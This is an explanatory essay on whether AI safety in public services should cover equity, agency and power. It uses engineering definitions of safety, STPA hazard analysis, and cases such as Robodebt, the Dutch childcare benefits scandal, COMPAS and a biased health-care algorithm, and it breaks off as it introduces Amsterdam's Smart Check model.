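# Equity, agency and power as parts of AI safety in public services

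## What safety means, and what is different about public services

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Much of this work concerns whether the model, the trained program that turns inputs into text, predictions or scores, does its job reliably, can be misused or produces harmful outputs. Governments now use such models in public services, including schools, policing, tax collection and welfare benefits. A body of work in safety engineering, ethics and policy holds that the safety of a public service also depends on who benefits from it, who controls it, who can challenge it and whose circumstances its designers had in mind.

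We begin with the definition of "safety" that engineers use, because whether that claim stretches the word or merely applies it depends on what the word originally meant.

### The engineering definition

ISO/IEC (1990), the two bodies behind many of the world's technical standards, defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". A later edition of the same guide, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines it as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable" and treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. Neither definition requires zero risk. *Safety aspects* warns that the public tends to understand "safe" as protected from every hazard, although some risk remains in all products and systems after the designers have done their work.

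The 2014 guide defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) take those categories as the baseline of safety science, the study of how accidents happen and how to prevent them. In this tradition, harm to health includes severe psychological injury, such as trauma, as well as physical injury. It does not include unfair treatment in itself, which safety specialists regarded as peripheral if they dealt with it at all.

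*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. According to the guide, the likelihood depends on how far people are exposed to a hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether those people can avoid or limit the harm. A person's ability to avoid or limit harm is therefore part of risk in the conventional engineering sense, even before considering rights or justice.

ISO/IEC defines a *hazard* as any potential source of harm. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety (the engineering discipline that finds and controls hazards across people, organisations and technology together), defines it more narrowly as a state of the system that leads to a loss when it meets the worst conditions in its surroundings. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her definition to AI. A ferry at sea with its bow doors open is in such a state. *Engineering a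 Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) describes how the Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge with its doors open, killing 193 passengers and crew, a few years after a sister ship had sailed with open doors and arrived without incident. The same hazard was present on both voyages, though only one ended in harm. Leveson's definition suits public services because an office can control which states it allows, such as a family's payments being stopped before anyone has checked the facts, even when it cannot control whether that family has savings.

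*Reliability* differs from safety in that it is how consistently a component does what its makers specified. A scoring model that gives the same file the same score every time, and meets the accuracy target in its contract, is reliable however the office uses the score. Leveson holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

### Acceptable to whom

The definition depends most on the word "unacceptable", and no measurement can settle which risks are unacceptable. ISO/IEC base tolerable risk on "the current values of society", and also take into account cost-effectiveness and the demands on a product. Fearnley and Habli state that decisions about acceptability involve value judgements, and that the criteria change with the sector and the application. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) calls such questions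 "trans-scientific", a term from Alvin Weinberg, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Engineers can inform the answers, but the questions are moral and political.

People in a society have different values, so they may disagree about whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose a service covers 100,000 people and seriously harms 100 of them in a year. The average risk is one in 1,000, which an official might well accept. But if 90 of the 100 come from a group of 5,000 people with irregular earnings, the risk is about one in 56 for that group and one in 9,500 for everybody else. The average is still one in 1,000, but whether the risk is judged acceptable now depends on who is asked, and on whether that includes the group of 5,000.

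Conventional safety practice already pays some attention to who bears a risk. Under the 2014 guide, whoever assesses a product has to identify its likely users, including vulnerable consumers and "others affected by the product", and estimate the risk to the group concerned. A vulnerable consumer is someone at greater risk because of age, literacy, physical or mental condition, or lack of access to safety information. But the guide has no rule for deciding between groups whose interests conflict, and the current values of society give little help when the groups disagree about those values.

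### The broad claim and its narrow rival

The broad claim is that a public service can do people serious harm even when its model does exactly what its makers intended. The service may fail some groups far more often than others, leave them no way to object, rest on assumptions that do not fit their lives, or give whoever controls it unchecked power over them. On this view, people responsible for safety should treat such failures as part of their job.

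On the narrower, competing view, safety is about models behaving as intended, and justice is a separate matter for ethics, law and politics. Someone can hold this view and care just as much about justice.

The field's most prominent reference work, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), uses a definition close to the narrow view. Its glossary defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction, where a malfunction is a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. Read strictly, this leaves out harm from a system that works as intended and is used by a well-meaning official. The report also covers "systemic risks", including risks to human autonomy, so its scope is wider than its definition. But it drops bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of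 AI capability and leave the rest to other assessments. This looks more like a division of labour than a judgement that bias is harmless.

*Mind the Gap!* (2025) traces the division to two diagnoses of failure. AI safety researchers often see a badly specified objective, while AI ethics researchers see institutions and technology together perpetuating old inequities. One difficulty for the narrow view is that system safety engineers count harm to others even when it comes from the system's intended purpose, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out. A model can therefore be unsafe because it faithfully follows a bad purpose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) take the broad view in *What Is AI Safety?* and want the field to cover every kind of harm from AI, including bias, but they concede that questions of power and legitimacy do not fit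 naturally into the language of reducing harm.

### Equity, agency and power

*Equity* is fairness in how benefits, errors and burdens fall on different groups, allowing for their different needs. An online-only claim form, for example, treats everyone identically but is inequitable because it shuts out people who have no internet connection.

*Agency* is people's ability to understand, influence, refuse or challenge what a system does to them or requires of them. (AI researchers also use the word in a different sense, for a machine's capacity to pursue goals by itself.) Bengio and colleagues define a related idea, human autonomy, as roughly the capacity to form one's own beliefs and goals and to act on them, with real options to choose from. Agency is narrower than autonomy because it concerns a person's position towards one particular system rather than their whole life. It can be assessed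 with concrete questions, such as whether a letter gave reasons and whether anybody answered the telephone.

A *power imbalance* is a gap between those who can set the terms of a system and those who must accept them. It can exist between a claimant and an office, and between the office and the company that supplies its software.

A public service that does well on equity, agency or power can still do badly on another of the three. A lottery for school places that gives every child the same odds is fair by most definitions, but if it allows no appeal, nobody can challenge the result. A benefits office might have an appeal panel that corrects every wrong decision within a week, but use scoring software owned by an outside company. Claimants can challenge decisions, but neither they nor the office control the software, because only the company can change it, and the company can raise the price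 when the contract ends. Another city might write and own its software and answer every appeal, but still make twice as many errors about disabled claimants as about anyone else.

European law comes close to putting all of this on one list. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 7*, which applies in stages from December 2027, the European Commission can add new uses to the Act's list of high-risk AI systems. In doing so it must consider, among other things:

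- whether harm could fall disproportionately on a particular group;
- whether people can reasonably opt out of the outcome;
- whether there is an imbalance of power between the people concerned and the deployer, meaning the body that uses the system;
- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome, and what redress the law provides.

The list does not settle what "safety" means. The drafters separated harm to health and safety from adverse impact on fundamental rights, so they regulate both without calling both "safety". The criterion on power also goes no further than the deployer, so it leaves out the gap between a city and its supplier.

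### What sets public services apart

Any of those criteria could apply to a bank or an employer. In public services they tend to apply all at once.

A person who needs housing support usually has to deal with the one office that pays it, whereas a customer who distrusts one bank's software can move to another bank. Unlike a shop, that office also has legal powers to demand documents, open an investigation, stop payments and reclaim money. In the 2014 guide's terms, people are highly exposed and have few ways to avoid harm, so the risk is greater even if the model is no worse than a commercial one.

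Harms are also more severe, because many users of public services have little to fall back on. A poorer household can lose its home over a stopped payment that a household with savings could absorb. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Dobbe relates, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many of them ran up steep debts and had to sell their homes or vehicles. The Dutch data protection authority concluded that a risk classification system had played a part.

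Public bodies must also treat people lawfully and have a legal basis for what they do to them. The Dutch government used a legal instrument called System Risk Indication (SyRI) to build risk profiles for detecting fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. In 2020 the Hague District Court ruled SyRI and its legislation unlawful under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges found that the legislation gave no information about which objective facts could justify concluding that someone posed an increased risk, an objection that would apply even if the profiles were accurate.

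None of these features is unique to the state, and the difference between public and private services is one of degree. Water companies have captive customers, and credit-scoring firms hold power over people who never chose them. Some of the differences also favour public services, since a city answers to voters and auditors in ways that a company does not.

Government uses of AI do not all raise the same concerns. *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, a May 2026 article by the campaign group Privacy International, describes several tools that the UK government has built for its own staff. Consult, which runs on OpenAI's model GPT-4o, sorts responses to public consultations. Extract supports urban planning, and Minute transcribes meetings. The government has also signed agreements with the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic to improve public services. None of the three tools picks out individuals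 for suspicion, but some of their errors are harder to catch than others. An official can correct a sentence that Minute transcribes wrongly, but if Consult files a group's objections under the wrong heading, ministers may never learn how strongly the group objected, and the people who wrote in will probably not find out about the mistake.

### A city that scores benefit claims

Suppose a city pays housing support to 20,000 households. Its staff cannot check every claim, so the city buys a model from an outside company, which trained it on records of the city's past investigations. Each month the model scores every claim, and investigators check the 400 with the highest scores. The contract requires at least 60% of those claims to contain an error, whether deliberate or not. The model has met that target every month.

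A household with a flagged claim receives a letter, in the city's official language, asking for payslips, bank statements and a tenancy agreement within 14 days. If the papers do not arrive in time, the city suspends the payment until they do. The letter does not mention the model. A household can appeal against a suspension but not against the flag.

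## How a reliable model can be part of an unsafe service

The city's scoring model meets its target every month, so it is reliable. But a household that has done nothing wrong can still lose its rent money because nobody at home could read a letter. Long before benefits offices used AI, engineers working on aircraft, spacecraft and cars found that a system can be unsafe even when its components work. The broad claim about safety is based on their explanation of why this happens.

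### Safety belongs to the whole system

Leveson holds that safety is an *emergent* property, which appears only when the parts of a system work together in a particular setting, so nobody can find it by inspecting the parts one at a time. But an engineer can measure the reliability of a single valve or a single model by testing how often it does its job.

For a long time the difference between reliability and safety mattered little in practice, because most accidents began with a broken component, so more reliable components made systems safer. Software weakened that link, because a program carries out its instructions even when they are wrong for the situation. Dobbe's 2022 chapter quotes Leveson's judgement that nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements, not coding errors. Requirements state what the software should do, so testing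 a program against them cannot reveal that they are wrong.

Roel Dobbe, who studies sociotechnical AI systems at Delft University of Technology, applies this argument to current AI policy in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). Dobbe argues that high reliability is not sufficient for safety, because accurate facial recognition also helps anyone who wants to single out and marginalise a group of people. High reliability is not necessary either. AI models that predict the weather for aviation are sometimes wrong, but other parts of the system keep flights safe despite these errors. Crews can update the forecast with live measurements, and pilots train for sudden changes.

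The facial recognition example is the weaker of the two because it depends on someone with bad intentions, and the narrow view of safety already covers malicious use. A harder case for the narrow view would be a tool that works as specified, serves an ordinary administrative purpose and still harms people.

### Failures that nobody caught

Some of the best-known AI accidents do not quite fit that description. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda, set out five technical problems ready for experiments. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared the field's technical vocabulary with real incidents by matching three of those problems to actual cases.

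One of the three is "safe exploration", which concerns the harm a system may do while it is still learning. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian, and the test driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review drivers' behaviour but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe give the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause. Dobbe's 2022 chapter states more precisely that US accident investigators named the driver's conduct as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the car's vision system did not detect a white lorry against a bright sky. The investigators also faulted a design that let the driver stop paying attention for long periods.

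A component failed in both crashes, so neither shows a reliable component causing harm. The crashes support the more modest claim that the companies could expect such failures from software still under development, and that the arrangements for catching them did not work.

At the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, by contrast, doctors' caution kept an unreliable tool from doing clinical harm. The center spent $62 million over five years on a treatment adviser built on IBM's Watson. Privacy law prevented the tool from using patient records, so it relied on guidelines and journal articles, and it could not adapt when a new drug changed the treatment of some lung cancers. No doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on actual patients, and the project closed.

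Raji and Dobbe's remaining case concerns power. Netflix ran a competition to improve its film recommendations, and subscribers sued over the exposure of their viewing records. In the technical agenda, such harm is a "side effect" that the designer did not anticipate. Raji and Dobbe object that whoever controls a system may know about the harm and accept it because they benefit from the system while the harm falls on others.

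### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is much closer to the hard case. It used no machine learning. The software compared the earnings benefit recipients reported to the welfare agency with the income employers reported to the tax office, and treated a mismatch as a possible overpayment.

Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax records usually covered a whole year, so the software averaged the annual income across fortnights. For example, suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no work, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000.

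The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. With earnings of A$1,000 she would have been due only A$50, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, when she was not overpaid at all. Averaging also understates her earnings in the fortnights when she worked, but that does not help her, because she claimed nothing then. The method gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it fails for people with irregular work, many of whom move on and off benefits for that very reason.

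Before Robodebt, staff treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate and could ask an employer for payroll records. Under the scheme, the agency told people to confirm or correct the figures themselves, often for work they had done years earlier. If they did not respond, the agency could use the average to calculate a debt.

In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the federal government, examined the software's rules and found the debts accurate given the information the department held, which was essentially a finding about reliability. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded before the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for a debt that relied on averaging.

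According to the Federal Court's June 2021 judgment approving a class action settlement, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval, after the claimants reopened the case in response to evidence from a public inquiry.

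That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal to Cabinet did not make this clear. The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. Death and severe psychological injury are harms under even the oldest engineering definition of safety, so Robodebt can be called unsafe without broadening the term.

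Engineers measure reliability against a specification, and the specification here required averaging. Software that averaged earnings as specified was therefore reliable in the engineering sense, although a defender of the narrow view could fairly call its bad estimates unreliable in everyday speech. Somebody had to look outside the software, at the law and at how casual workers earn their money, to see that averaging was wrong. Better earnings data would have removed most of the false debts, but it would not have changed the decision to make people disprove debts that the government had never proved.

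### Finding the hazards in advance

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such problems before they hurt anyone. It treats safety as a matter of control, in which a person or software has to keep the system out of hazardous states. The analyst looks for ways that control could fail and produces a set of *constraints*, such as the rule that a passenger train cannot move while a door is open.

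The analyst first lists the losses that people want to prevent. For the city's housing support, these might be a household losing its home, a household carrying an undeserved debt or suspicion, and the city paying incorrect claims. The analyst then names the hazards. One is that an eligible household's payment has stopped before anyone has checked the facts, and another is that a mistaken flag remains on a household's record.

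The next step is to map who controls whom. The council sets the rules and the budget. Managers sign the contract with the software company, which controls the model, and instruct the investigators, who control the payments. Information also has to travel back up this chain, or the people at the top cannot correct anything. If managers see how many flagged claims contained an error but not how many households fell behind on rent, the service could do harm every month and they would see only that the model had met its target.

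According to Dobbe's 2022 chapter, anyone controlling a process needs a clear goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an accurate understanding of how the process works. The city's investigators have the power to stop and restart payments. But they can observe only whether the papers have arrived, so a household that could not read the letter looks the same to them as one that is hiding something.

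Once the map is complete, the analyst asks how each action could become unsafe. There are four ways in STPA, and the city's service has an example of each.

| How control fails | Example in the city | Constraint | Effect of a more accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone takes an unsafe action | The office suspends an eligible household because its papers are missing | Officials must reach the household and establish a reason before suspending payment | Fewer households with correct claims face the deadline |
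| Nobody takes a necessary action | An investigator clears a claim but leaves the flag on file | Clearing a claim must also remove the flag | Fewer mistaken flags, but those that remain stay on file |
| The action comes at the wrong time | The appeal panel restores a payment after the rent was due | Payments must continue until the panel decides | None on the delay |
| The action lasts too long or ends too soon | A suspension continues while the papers wait in a queue | Payments must restart on the day the papers arrive | None on the delay |

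The model can do little about the first hazard. At the contract's minimum accuracy, 240 of the 400 flagged claims contain an error and 160 are correct. Suppose a tenth of the households miss the 14-day deadline, whether or not their claim contains an error. The city then suspends 40 households a month, 16 of which had correct claims. If a better model raised the share of flagged claims with errors to 90%, only 4 of the 40 suspended households would have correct claims, and with a perfect model none would.

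That is a real improvement for the households concerned. But in every version, even with the perfect model, the city would stop 40 payments a month before anyone had checked the facts. That total depends on the number of letters and the share of people who miss the deadline. Many of those households might have made a small mistake and still be entitled to most of the money. Requiring an official to reach the household first would remove the hazard without changing the model.

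STPA finds only the hazards that lead to losses someone has chosen to list. If the city listed only the money it loses to wrong claims, an analyst could follow every step correctly and find nothing wrong with the 14-day rule. The method also does not show how often a hazard will occur, so an office with little money still needs other evidence to decide what to fix first.

### Two Dutch welfare systems

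Researchers at Delft have applied STPA to real cases, but only after the event. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe used it to analyse the Dutch childcare benefits scandal in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* and found three mechanisms that safety engineers already knew from other fields.

Several divisions of the tax administration could enter and change risk signals in the same database, each by its own standards, so caseworkers could not tell who had registered a signal or acted on it. The administration also kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence, who stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average. Risk models sent any signal about a person on the list to a caseworker for a personal check, which raised the chance that someone would find fraud, rightly or wrongly. Until 2019, the administration used data from the list to train and test those models.

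The third mechanism was a misunderstood checkbox. A tick meant that a case needed further assessment, but staff at the debt collection centre had been told otherwise and took it as proof of fraud. People with a tick therefore lost the right to a personal payment plan. A more accurate model might have weakened the feedback from the monitoring list, but it could not have corrected the staff's misunderstanding of the tick.

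Rotterdam's fraud model matches the imaginary city even more closely. Until 2021, the municipality used it to choose which people on long-term social assistance to re-examine, and in 2019 it accounted for 22% of the fraud investigations launched. In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) analysed the whole process from public documents and identified five types of hazard. They found that several major hazards would have remained even if the model had been simple enough for officials to follow directly how it reached its scores.

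The Rotterdam case shows that a popular fix for opaque models leaves much of a welfare service unchanged. This evidence covers one kind of technical fix and comes from reasoning about documents, not from a trial. Because the Rotterdam model also performed poorly, the case does not show that a good model would have done the same damage.

### What officials see as the risks

There is little evidence on whether public bodies already think this way. Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues (2024) interviewed twelve Dutch professionals at ten public organisations for *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector*. Some worked with machine learning as data scientists or managers, while others supervised its use. The researchers asked open questions about risks and how to reduce them, then sorted the answers using concepts from Leveson's work.

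The interviewees did not see the risks as purely technical. Their answers fell into five groups:

- complicated organisations with unclear responsibilities;
- a weak safety culture;
- lack of knowledge among users and managers;
- poor data and algorithms;
- systems too complex for anyone to oversee.

One interviewee described a citizen who kept getting wrong decisions until all the agencies involved met. They discovered that the body receiving the data had understood it differently from the body that supplied it. Several interviewees worried that checklists encourage staff to tick boxes instead of thinking about danger. Another knew of an organisation that was using a model despite its very low accuracy.

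Delfos and colleagues also found four gaps in what the interviewees said. Nobody set out explicit safety goals and constraints, so it was unclear which accidents a service had to prevent. The interviewees recognised causes outside the technology but did not account for them in design. For example, they tended to treat biased data as something to repair inside the model. They said little about a full structure of control, from legislators down to caseworkers. They also overlooked how systems tend to drift towards higher risk as pressure to save money wears down precautions. In the imaginary city, investigators might telephone every household before a suspension during the first year, then stop because the calls take time and nothing has gone wrong.

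The gaps are plausible, but the study cannot establish how common they are. It interviewed only twelve people, all from one country and none an expert in system safety. Someone who does not mention a control structure in an open interview may still work within one. The researchers also sorted the answers using the theory they wanted to test, which makes agreement with it easier to find. They acknowledge that the study cannot show that their approach is the best or only way to understand these systems.

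In the opinion article *Beyond Safe Models*, Terren (2025) proposes that regulators examine the institution as well as the model. They would ask what the institution's incentives reward, whether it has the staff and legal safeguards to use the tool responsibly, who answers for its decisions, and whether it can notice new harms. Terren faults the EU AI Act for giving deployers procedural duties, such as keeping records, without assessing whether they can use the system well. Terren offers no way to score these qualities, but a regulator who had asked about them in 2015 would have had good reason to stop Robodebt.

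### The definition of a system, and the case for working on models

Dobbe wrote the 2025 policy brief in response to the first full *International AI Safety Report*. That edition's glossary defined a system as one or more models combined with components such as user interfaces or content filters. Dobbe objects that this describes only the technical part and leaves out the people who use it. Anyone who relies on this definition will tend to overlook remedies such as staff training, working procedures or a ban on certain uses. The glossary also defined safety as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", which in Dobbe's view directs attention to what the model produces instead of what happens to people. Dobbe credits the report with recognising the need for system safety approaches, although its executive summary does not mention this need.

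The 2026 edition meets part of this criticism. Bengio and colleagues now define safety in terms of harm rather than harmful outputs, include STPA in the glossary, and list system safety analysis among the ways to assess risk. But they still define a "system" as a combination of models and other components, with a chat interface as the example. This definition does not mention people, although STPA is a method for studying how people and technology interact. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also makes system safety assessment a separate research area, but gives it less than a page.

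There is still a good case for working on models. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot inspect every office that will use it, but can correct a fault once for all of them. Local offices can also do little about some dangers. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Appeal panels and caseworker training would not reduce that risk. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argued in 2016 that technical problems would matter more as AI systems took on important functions in society, and this has held up well.

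Dobbe accepts that model-level techniques can improve reliability, but argues that a claim about safety means nothing until somebody specifies the setting, and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. That goes too far for the weapons example, because a model that gives any member of the public effective help with weapons is dangerous in almost every setting. It also overstates the disagreement, because a developer who restricts a model is controlling a hazard in a larger system, as Leveson's method recommends when the developer is best placed to act. For the housing service, the city is usually best placed, because the company can improve the scores but only the city can decide what happens to a household that does not answer a letter.

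## Who benefits and who bears the errors

The city's contract sets a single accuracy target for all households combined. The company can meet it every month while most of the harm from wrong flags falls on one group. The model may make more mistakes about that group, or predict an outcome that poorly fits the group's circumstances. Or it may make the same mistakes about everyone, but only some households can recover from them.

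### Identical performance, unequal errors

Suppose a neighbouring city tests its own model on two groups of 1,000 claimants each. Group A has 100 irregular claims, meaning claims that contain an error, and group B has 200. In both groups, the model flags 60% of the irregular claims, and half of the claims it flags are irregular.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular claims | 100 | 200 |
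| Irregular claims flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Correct claims | 900 | 800 |
| Correct claims flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Share of correct claims flagged | 6.7% | 15% |
| Share of all claims sorted correctly | 90% | 80% |

The model sorts 1,700 of the 2,000 claims correctly, an overall accuracy of 85%. Yet a person in group B with a correct claim has a 15% chance of being flagged, compared with 6.7% in group A. Group B has more irregular claims, so the model raises more flags there, and half of those flags are wrong. The wrong flags are also spread over fewer people, because group B has only 800 correct claims.

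Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how these rates depend on one another. The formula uses four quantities:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of all claims that are irregular;
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right;
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of irregular claims that the model misses;
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of correct claims that the model flags.

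They always satisfy this identity:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The model rightly flags a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of all claims. For every right flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the share of all claims wrongly flagged. Dividing that by 1 − *p*, the share of claims that are correct, gives the false positive rate. The rate is 0.1/0.9 × 1 × 0.6, or 6.7%, for group A and 0.2/0.8 × 1 × 0.6, or 15%, for group B.

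If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) gives the two exceptions: equal base rates, or a model that separates the two kinds of case perfectly. The city could lower group B's false positive rate to 6.7% in two ways, but each creates a new inequality. If half of the flags must still be right, the model can catch only 53 of group B's 200 irregular claims, or 27% instead of 60%. If the model must still catch 60%, then 69% of its flags in group B will be right, compared with 50% in group A, so a flag will be weaker evidence against a person in group A.

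### What the identity proves about fairness

Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores how likely an American defendant is to be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida, and called the program biased because, among defendants who were not arrested again, it had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk but only 23.5% of white defendants. The company replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both sets of figures were right. The rearrest rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool whose high-risk label is right equally often for both groups must produce some gap in error rates.

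The identity therefore proves that a gap in false positive rates alone is not evidence that a model applies different standards to two groups, and that tuning cannot satisfy every measure at once. It does not establish which measure matters. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and notes that an instrument can satisfy a fairness criterion and still do disproportionate harm, depending on how people use it.

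The philosopher Robert Long (2020) goes further in *Fairness in machine learning*, arguing that equal false positive rates have nothing to do with fairness. The organisers of a caving trip, for example, might have to exclude anyone over six feet tall while knowing only each person's stride length. Stride predicts height equally well for men and women, but more men are tall, so a single cut-off wrongly excludes a larger share of eligible men than of eligible women. To equalise these rates, the organisers would have to turn away women with the same stride length as men they accept, although both are equally likely to be too tall. The neighbouring city would likewise have to investigate people in group A while leaving alone people in group B whose claims are just as likely to be irregular.

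This is a good argument against making equal false positive rates a rule, but somebody in group B with a correct claim still has a 15% risk of being wrongly flagged. The city can lower that risk without breaking Long's rule. Suppose a better model still catches 60% of irregular claims in each group, but 80% of its flags are right. The number of people wrongly flagged falls from 180 to 45, and the false positive rates fall to 1.7% and 3.75%. The second rate is still 2.25 times the first, because the base rates alone fix that ratio. The city can still choose how many people it wrongly flags and what it does to them afterwards.

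The identity also takes the base rates as given. Group B's 200 irregular claims are the ones that investigators recorded, and investigators may have checked group B more closely. Long makes a similar point about COMPAS, which is supposed to measure reoffending but can use only data on rearrests.

### A target that stands in badly for need

A model learns to predict a recorded outcome, called its *label*. The label is often a substitute for something nobody recorded, and the substitution can harm one group even when the model predicts the label accurately.

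The standard example comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. Because a high score brought extra care, the algorithm's errors harmed people whose scores were too low.

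Obermeyer and colleagues obtained risk scores, insurance claims and medical records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

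The algorithm, which did not use race, predicted the cost of each patient's care about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so predicted cost understated their need relative to white patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, but the researchers suggest that poverty still makes it harder to reach a doctor, and that mistrust and discrimination also reduce the care people receive.

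To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors had corrected very little of this gap. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised their share to 26.9%.

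The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. The manufacturer and the researchers then tested a label that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. This reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%, which showed that the bias came mainly from the choice of what to predict. In 2019, use of the new label in hospitals was still only planned.

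In the US, private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans as an alternative to traditional Medicare, and an algorithm adjusts what the government pays them. In *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) found two ways to meet fairer spending targets without making the algorithm's predictions less accurate, but they warn that better algorithms alone cannot eliminate health disparities.

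Often there is no better label to switch to, and collecting more data can make matters worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show why in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, using arrests as an example. Suppose two people have identical arrest records, but one lives where the police patrol heavily. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest. A model that uses the neighbourhood will correctly predict that this person is more likely to be arrested again, but an official who reads the score as a forecast of crime will be more wrong than if the model had left the neighbourhood out.

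Zanger-Tishler and colleagues propose leaving out a piece of information if, given everything else in the model, it is linked to the label (such as arrest) in one direction and to the true outcome (such as offending) in the other. Nobody can observe the true outcome, so applying this rule depends on assumptions about it. When they tested the rule on real arrest data, they had to simulate the data on offending. A welfare office has the same problem if its investigators visit some districts more than others. Adding a claimant's district would help the model match past findings but might make it worse at finding irregular claims.

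### Equal errors, unequal costs

Even a model with a perfect label and equal error rates can put one group at greater risk, because risk also depends on how severe the harm from each error is. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 correct claims, and the office wrongly suspends 50 payments in each. One in ten households in the first group and six in ten in the second have too little saved to cover a month's rent. If savings make no difference to which households the model picks, about 5 households in the first group and 30 in the second will be unable to pay their rent.

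When an office decides how suspicious a claim must be before anyone investigates, it could consider how much a mistaken investigation would harm the household. Suppose that catching an irregular claim does the public 300 units of good, and that investigating a correct one does 100 units of harm. An investigation is then worthwhile if the chance of an irregularity exceeds 100/(100 + 300), or 25%. For a household without savings, the harm might be 300 units, which raises the threshold to 50%. Long holds that a fair procedure uses such thresholds to give proper weight to the interests of everyone exposed to a wrong decision, so his account seems to allow a higher threshold for these households.

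In practice the office would need to know each household's savings and put a monetary value on its distress, and people would disagree about both. It is simpler to keep paying the household until an official has checked the facts, which removes most of the difference but not all the harm. When Amnesty International interviewed people about benefits investigations in Denmark, one compared the experience to having a gun constantly pointed at them, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

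### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam set out in 2019 to avoid all of these problems. Its caseworkers screened welfare applications and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of those investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the screening so that investigators could investigate fewer people and find a larger share of faulty applications.

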